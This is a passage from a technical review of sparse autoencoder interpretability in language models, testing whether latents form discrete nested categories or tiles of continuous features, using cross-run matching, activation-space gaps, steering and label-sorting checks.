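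Some mutual exclusion comes from the autoencoder itself. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, point out that in a TopK autoencoder, a latent that starts to fire forces another off. A tester can estimate this effect from the couplings between unrelated latents that fire equally often. Bolik and colleagues also grouped words by the latents they activate in Gemma 3 270M. These groups matched human categories such as birds no better than groups based on the raw activation vectors did.

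### Training again from a different random start

When the autoencoder is retrained, borders between real categories should recur, while arbitrary borders should fall in different places. The usual way of matching latents between runs is too lenient to detect moved borders, because it accepts any pair of decoder directions with a cosine of at least 0.7. If four or more tiles divide a circle evenly, every tile lies within 45° of some tile in any rotated copy, which gives a cosine of at least 0.707, so all of them would count as stable however far the borders had moved.

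Suppose ten tiles of 36° each rotate by half their width. Each tile's best match has a cosine of 0.95, but the Jaccard overlap between the two firing sets is only 0.33. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the encoder and decoder cosines to both exceed 0.7 and to give the same pairing. Rotated tiles could pass this rule too, since their encoder directions rotate with them.

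Measuring the borders directly would be better. For a temperature family, a tester could record the temperature at which each latent's activation overtakes its neighbour's, repeat this for perhaps 20 training runs, and check whether the values cluster. This experiment has not been done, and recurring borders wouldn't prove that the latents are categories, because the borders of tiles might recur too. A tiling can rotate freely around an evenly filled circle, but the ends of an open range may fix its position, and a latent may settle near common values, such as round numbers, in every run.

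Bhalla and colleagues found some support for the idea that dictionaries capture the same manifold but divide it into different tiles. They compared different types of autoencoder trained on the same model. The decoder directions matched poorly, and so did the activations on random text, but the activations matched well on inputs from a single manifold. They suggest that dictionaries differ between runs partly because a manifold can be tiled in equally valid ways.

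A child may also be missing from the next run because it is rare and contributes little to the reconstruction. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random start, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs by the 0.7 cosine rule, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable ones fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones.

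Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs span much the same region of activation space, which has fewer dimensions than the region the stable latents span. Tiling would produce this result, but a simulation with separate features crowded into a few dimensions produced it too. In that simulation, the autoencoders found the right region without recovering the individual features.

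*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* replaces the yes-or-no match with a division of each latent's average squared activation among latents in the other dictionary that have similar activation patterns. For a recurring category, nearly all of that quantity should go to one counterpart, while for a tile that has shifted by half its width, about half should go to each of two. This prediction is also inferred from the geometry.

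Real matches can be lopsided. In two dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories, the method assigned 98.75% of the squared activation of one latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" to a single latent in the other dictionary, but this made up only 54.76% of that second latent's total. Weak latents also caused a disproportionate part of the mismatch between runs, and in larger models the latents with the lowest 10% of total squared activation accounted for 28% to 40% of it. The method's smoothing term spreads each latent's activation over several matches, so an even split is evidence of tiling only if it persists when the smoothing is weak.

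### Gaps between children in activation space

If a variable is continuous in the model, some texts should produce activation vectors between the typical vectors of neighbouring children, whereas categories should leave gaps between those vectors.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, developed two measures for a related question. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation turns it into two independent features, or into two features that never occur together. For a cloud of points $f$ in a plane, the separability index $S$ and the mixture index $M_\epsilon$ are

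$$S(f) = \min I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates after a rotation, and $I$ is their mutual information, which is zero if they are independent. $S$ is the lowest value of $I$ over all rotations. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin straight band. A high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$ suggest that the feature can't be reduced.

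Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder directions, then ranked the clusters by the two indices. The clusters for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th.

A high rank is not evidence of continuity. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an evenly filled circle has a mixture index of about 0.22, and seven equally spaced points on that circle have an index of 0.29. Separability is high for both, because one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. The days of the week in GPT-2 formed seven clumps with nothing between them.

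Engels and colleagues therefore looked for points between the days in another model, Mistral 7B, using phrases such as "very late on Monday". The vectors for late times lay closer to the next day, and those for early times lay closer to the previous day. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) also treats continuity as evidence. If the vector for midnight on Tuesday lies between those for Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some reason to speak of one multidimensional feature instead of a collection of simpler ones.

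Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) repeated this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B with 22 clock times in *Spokes, not a Ring*, and their result looks much weaker. The time of day moved a weekday's vector around the ring by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the vector by similar amounts. Nearly all of the variation due to the hour (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

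Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps either. When a sentence said that a flight usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the vector mostly stayed in line with one of the two days. It moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even, and at even odds it was 21% to 27% closer than when the sentence named one day with certainty.

They analysed 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text that each ended in a weekday. The activation vectors for one day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 of the radius apart. If the clouds are round and bell-shaped, the density halfway between two days is about the same as at the days themselves, so a plot of the vectors would show no gaps between days.

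Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the vectors for all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed it by putting each day into every excerpt and subtracting the average of the seven vectors. The scatter fell to 0.23. By the same calculation, the density halfway between two days is then about 4% of the density at a day. A tester could use this method on any family whose members can replace one another in a sentence.

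Gaps can also come from the inputs. A set of prompts with only a few temperatures will produce separate clumps however the model represents temperature, and ordinary text can leave similar gaps because people tend to write round numbers. The test needs inputs with deliberately chosen intermediate values.

### Steering from one child to the next

Another way to look for continuity is to move an activation vector gradually from one child's typical vector to the next and watch the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues did this for several variables at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They divided each variable's range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the vectors in each bin and moved in small steps from one average to the next. For temperature, the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning" changed gradually.

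The path between two values affects how a model's predictions change. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the averages for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Probability passed from each value to the next in order when they moved along the curve, but jumped between values that weren't adjacent when they moved in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that straight paths push a model's predictions away from the intended distribution. An abrupt change may therefore mean only that the path left the manifold.

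A smooth change is also weak evidence, since Wurgaft and colleagues obtained one for letters, and there is no letter halfway between M and N. They steered at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where small changes in the vector become small changes in the word probabilities almost directly, whether or not the concept is continuous.

Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2 instead, which leaves the model many layers in which to process the change. Equal steps around the ring then hardly changed the output near each weekday but changed it a lot in between. They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2, in any direction, affects layer 28, and found seven low points, one at each weekday. The pattern also appeared in Mistral 7B, and in GPT-2 XL mainly for changes along the ring.

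The names of the days explain part of this pattern. When Gupta and colleagues removed weekday words from the output, the steps became smaller but didn't disappear. In a separate experiment, they asked the model to predict the hour a train leaves. Moving the weekday halfway towards the next one shifted the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along the direction that separates early from late times, which lies outside the ring, shifted it by one to two hours.

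Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not always indicate a natural state of the model. They also studied only one concept, weekdays, which has seven discrete values. The most useful next experiment is probably to repeat theirs on a continuous concept such as temperature or hue. If that also produced steps, the steps for weekdays would be much weaker evidence for categories.

### Clumps along a continuum

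The weekdays in Llama form separate clumps, arranged in calendar order around a ring. Seven latents, one per day, would be real categories even if neighbours overlapped and late-layer steering looked smooth. Colour could be a different kind of mixed case, because hue varies continuously but writers use few colour names. The vectors may therefore be dense around red and blue and sparser, though not absent, in between.

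In such cases it is more useful to measure how deep the gaps are and check whether the borders between children fall in them. One measure of depth is the density halfway between two children divided by the density at their centres, where 100% would mean no gap. For the weekdays, this ratio is about 4% once the effect of context is removed. A family at 40% is partly discrete, and any cut-off between the two explanations would be a convention.

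Whether latents are tiles or categories can also depend on how many there are. With seven latents, each weekday can have its own latent, with every border in a gap between clumps. If a wider dictionary used 21 latents for the same ring, some borders would have to run through the clumps, and the latents on either side could be tiles of a single day.

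## Whether the children's labels name discrete categories

The other half of the nesting test concerns what the latents mean. A person could read examples and describe three or four children, but a dictionary can hold millions of latents, so language models write most labels. These labels are less reliable than the firing counts because they depend heavily on which examples the labelling model was given.

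### How a latent gets its label

Researchers usually label a latent by having a language model read the texts on which it fires most strongly and write a short description. A judge, often the same model, then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other texts. The label's score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first released in 2024, used Claude 3 Opus for both steps and found that latents scored better on average than single neurons.

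The inner tile from the arc example shows how much the strongest examples can leave out. It fires on 3,600 inputs spread over 36°, with the highest activation at the centre. The top 20 inputs all lie within 0.1° of the centre and cover about half a percent of the tile. If the arc stood for temperature, all 20 texts would mention practically the same temperature, and the labelling model could reasonably describe a distinct category. But a neighbouring tile also fires on 1,600 of the 3,600 inputs, so a random sample of 20 would contain about nine of these borderline cases. Real activations also depend on the surrounding text, so the top examples would vary more, but they would still be concentrated near the middle of the range.

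In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that some labels OpenAI's o4-mini wrote for latents in Llama-3.1-8B cover only part of what activates the latent. One latent is labeled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it also fires on "exposure" in photography. Another is labeled as being about climate change but fires on 96.67% of tokens. As a parent, it would contain nearly every other latent, though its label suggests a specific topic.

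An arbitrary direction in a model's activation space can also get a convincing label. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Annotators read the sentences with the highest values along a direction. They found a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates and 82% for random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real similarities between sentences, but they weren't evidence that a direction was special. One coordinate got three incompatible descriptions from three collections of text, which is a good reason to write labels on one corpus and check them on another.

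A better procedure would draw examples from the whole range of activations and include near misses, which are inputs on which a sibling fires but the child doesn't. Sampling alone may not be enough, though. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, note that critics have also called examples from several activation levels potentially misleading.

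### What the labels have to do

A label picks out a set of inputs too, namely those it describes correctly. Call this set $L_c$ for a child with firing set $S_c$. Makelov and colleagues compare the two sets by precision and recall, and combine these into an $F_1$ score:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|S_c \cap L_c|}{|S_c|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|S_c \cap L_c|}{|L_c|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

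Suppose a latent labelled "commas" fires on 4,000 tokens, 3,900 of them commas, in a corpus with 5,200 commas. Its precision is 0.975, its recall 0.75 and its $F_1$ score 0.85. The latent's top examples can only reveal problems with precision. Finding the 1,300 commas it missed, which another latent may have absorbed, requires searching for inputs that fit the label.

Even accurate labels support refinement only if they name kinds rather than degrees. One way to check is to try writing an input halfway between two labels, which is easy for "mild" and "hot" but impossible for a comma and a question mark. An ordinary word can seem to name a kind when it actually names a range of degrees. "Teenager", for example, has exact limits at 13 and 20, although nothing about ageing changes abruptly on either birthday.

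If two children never fire on the same input, their labels should also be mutually exclusive. If both labels could be true of one input, at least one is too broad or misses a condition. Children that sometimes fire together should have compatible labels, such as "digits" and "encodes readable text" for two of the base64 latents.

The children's labels should together cover the parent's concept, except for a remainder that a person can also describe. If a punctuation latent's children are labelled "comma", "period" and "question mark", the labels leave out brackets, which is harmless if the uncovered tokens really are brackets. If the uncovered tokens share nothing that distinguishes them from the covered ones, the children are probably arbitrary pieces.

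Finally, the labels should predict which sibling fires on new inputs. This requirement is the easiest to test directly.

### A blind sorting check

For each child, the tester randomly samples inputs, say 100, that were not used for labelling and on which that child activates more strongly than its siblings. A human or model judge sees the inputs and labels but not the activations, and for each input picks one label or answers that none fits. The table uses invented numbers for three temperature latents to illustrate this.

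| Strongest latent | Judge picks "freezing" | "mild" | "hot" | No label fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 81 | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| Mild | 14 | 70 | 13 | 3 |
| Hot | 0 | 18 | 80 | 2 |

The judge agrees with the latents on 231 of 300 inputs (77%), and all 62 confusions are between neighbours on the temperature scale. It also matters how strongly the latents fired on those inputs. If 42 of the confusions fall among the 75 inputs with the weakest activations, the judge is right on at most 33 of those 75. If the labels were commas, periods and question marks, the judge should sort even weakly activating inputs almost perfectly.

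A high score doesn't establish that the labels name discrete categories. The labels "below 10 °C", "10 to 20 °C" and "above 20 °C" divide a continuous range, yet a judge could use them to sort tiles almost perfectly if the latents happened to switch near 10 and 20 °C. A low score is ambiguous too, because the problem may be the labels or the latents. The tester can find out which by repeating the check with ten examples from each child in place of its label. If sorting improves sharply, the labels were the problem.

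McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, proposes a closely related measure, the discrimination score, but hasn't yet run it. For a latent $f$ with label $E(f)$, the tester selects a set $D(f)$ of $k$ similar latents. For each similar latent $g$, the judge compares a text $t^+$ on which only $f$ fires with a text $t^-$ on which only $g$ fires:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} P\big[\,J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\,\big]$$

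Here $J$ is the judge's estimate of how likely $f$ is to fire on the text, given the label. A label that fits both latents equally well scores about 0.5. McCann selects the latents with the highest Jaccard overlap with $f$, which would be a poor choice for the nesting test because it would leave out siblings that partition their parent. These siblings never fire together, so their Jaccard overlap is 0. A tester should add them by hand.

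### How often latents share a label

The usual label score can't replace a comparison between siblings, because the judge evaluates one latent at a time. "Punctuation" may predict fairly well when a comma latent fires and when a period latent fires, so both latents can score well with the same label.

McCann measured how often labels were shared among 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70m that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the latents shared theirs with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. On average, a label provided 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a latent, which leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely latents.

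These numbers probably overstate the problem for siblings, because they combine two models and many layers. The "plural nouns" latents come from 18 layers, and latents in different layers can't be siblings in one dictionary. Of the 106 labels that occurred more than once, 60 appeared in several layers. Some labels pose a bigger problem for the nesting test. For example, ten latents at a single place in a model share the label "she". McCann expects machine-written labels to be at least as repetitive but hasn't measured them.

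Newer labelling methods aim for more specific descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) measures the similarity of labels and of decoder directions for 2,000 latents from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. In its examples, the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, tend to be broader, while its own labels distinguish dissimilar latents better. But it treats similar labels for similar latents as a good result, so the comparison doesn't show whether the labels distinguish siblings. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) gives its judge strict instructions, including that a list of terms is acceptable only if the terms describe one property. The judge also rates latents one at a time.

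### Five latents for coffee

Ronge and colleagues ran something close to a sorting check on a real dictionary. Of the roughly 32,000 latents in a dictionary for layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, five have labels about coffee. For each label, they chose ten terms that should fit it better than the other four labels, such as "WiFi" for café culture. They measured how strongly all five latents responded to every term. They rescaled the activations, so the values are comparable only within a column.

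| Latent's label (shortened) | Drinks terms | General coffee terms | Experience terms | Café terms | Cultural terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
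| Coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the labels separated the latents, the highest value in each column would be on the diagonal. This is true of two of the five columns, and one would be expected by chance. The latent for coffee in general responds more strongly than any other to terms about coffee's cultural significance, with almost four times the value of the latent with the matching label.

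Some of this reflects the design of the test. The drinks latent fires after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" by itself, so a list of separate terms puts it at a disadvantage. The researchers also didn't look for a parent latent, so the five may not be siblings in the sense of the nesting test. The table is better evidence that the labels are poor than that the latents are interchangeable.

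Latents with identical labels can differ even more. Three latents in layers 6, 19 and 29 share the label "references to coffee", yet they respond differently to the same text about coffee. The one in layer 29 responds to the letters "coff" and also fires on "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* warns that explanations, firing patterns and effects on output can give different answers about whether two latents match, as they do here.

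### Seven names on a ring

Even perfect labels can't settle whether the latents are discrete categories or tiles of a continuous feature. Seven latents named after the days of the week would have perfect labels, because the names are discrete and mutually exclusive, cover the whole week, and make sorting trivial. But the days lie on a ring in activation space, and the labels would be just as good if the model represented the week as a smooth cycle.

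Bhalla and colleagues mapped which latent responds most strongly at each point in the space around that ring. They sampled throughout the three dimensions in which the weekday vectors vary most, including points that none of their prompts had produced. The latents divided this space into regions, each selective for a day. These regions also cover the stretches between days, but a labelling model gets no examples from those stretches if every text it is given names a day. To learn whether the stretches are empty, a researcher has to examine the activation vectors, as Gupta and colleagues did when they found separate clumps.

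Like the names, the ring does not settle whether the categories are discrete. Engels and colleagues found circles for days and months, but Shi and colleagues describe another way such circles could form. A network that compresses twelve correlated one-dimensional features can arrange them in a similar circle without any single continuous variable behind them. How a model uses the circle is a separate question. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, swapping in only the circular part of another prompt's activations reproduced most of the effect of swapping in the whole layer. GPT-2 small also has clean circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

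### Ten latents without names

In the opposite case, a family's firing sets look like a partition, but nobody can name the pieces. Makelov and colleagues reported an early example in 2024, the position attribute in GPT-2 small. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The attribute records whether the name that occurs only once comes first or second in the opening clause, so it has two values.

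The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a model component that helps choose the right name. Each of the ten or more latents for the attribute fired on prompts with the same name order, and their firing sets hardly overlapped. If the parent's set is all prompts with one name order, containment and multiplicity should both be close to 1 for the latents that belong to it.

Makelov and colleagues searched for labels systematically. They compared each latent's firing set with the name order, individual names, combinations of a name and an order, and groups of up to ten names, and kept the description with the highest $F_1$ score. The pieces of the position attribute still had no clear meaning. They weren't just noise, because dictionaries trained from other random starts and on other data produced pieces more similar than chance would predict.

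The model itself may need only two values. The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each name order and edited prompts by replacing one average with the other. The edited model gave the intended prediction more than 80% of the time. This suggests that the ten pieces reflect the dictionary more than the model, but it doesn't rule out that the pieces have separate roles. Shi and colleagues found no later study that tested whether they do.

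This is a historical case from a small model, with dictionaries that the researchers trained on artificial prompts and didn't tune much. It shows that such families can exist but not how common they are. This family should not count as refinement under the nesting test, because its labels fail. But a missing label is weaker evidence than a wrong one, because a model may represent distinctions that people have no words for.

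### Scoring meaning without labels

The abstractness score of Grandien and colleagues compares a latent's inputs with one another, so it needs no labels. For a latent $f$, the formula is

$$s_m(f) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_f(x_i)\,\tilde{a}_f(x_j)\,\mathrm{sim}\big(e(x_i), e(x_j)\big)}{\sum_{i,j} \tilde{a}_f(x_i)\,\tilde{a}_f(x_j)}$$

Here $\tilde{a}_f(x)$ is the activation rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $e(x)$ is the image's vector, and sim is the cosine. A child should score higher than its parent. Grandien and colleagues measure sibling similarity by taking a weighted average of the vectors of the 20 images that activate each child most strongly, then averaging the cosines between these vectors over all pairs of siblings.

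They checked both measures on ImageNet, treating each class as a latent that is active on that class's images. This gave the 0.94 for abstractness and a sibling similarity of 0.86. The sibling similarity is hard to judge without a value for randomly paired classes, because randomly chosen CLIP latents reach a similarity of about 0.6 in some dictionaries.

Neither measure detects discreteness, because tiles of one variable are more specific than their parent and similar to one another, just as real sub-concepts are. In the arc example, if every firing counts equally, the average cosine between two inputs is 0.68 across the parent's 120° and 0.97 across a child's 36°, so all four tiles pass the abstractness test. Their sibling similarity is about 0.65, compared with roughly 0 for random directions in a high-dimensional space.

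The measures also become less informative further down a hierarchy. In the Matryoshka autoencoder with nested sparsity, second-level latents were clearly more specific than first-level ones, but deeper levels hardly differed. The average Jaccard overlap between a latent and its closest sibling rose from 0.07 on the first level to 0.49 on the second. Siblings that share so many images are likely to get nearly identical labels and would be hard to separate with a sorting check.

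Looking at the images revealed mismatches that the scores did not reflect. One hierarchy put angels under birds, probably because both have wings and feathers. Another grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool". CLIP learned from images paired with captions, so it can group visually different things that share a word.

The children's labels in both groups name discrete, mutually exclusive categories, so the problem is how they relate to the parent. An angel isn't a kind of bird, and no single sense of "pool" covers both swimming and billiards. But the parent's label might be wrong. Angels would belong if "birds" became "things with feathered wings", and "things called pool" would cover the other group. Almost any family can pass the test if the tester can reword the parent's label after seeing the children, so the tester should choose that label before seeing them, using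 only the parent's own examples.
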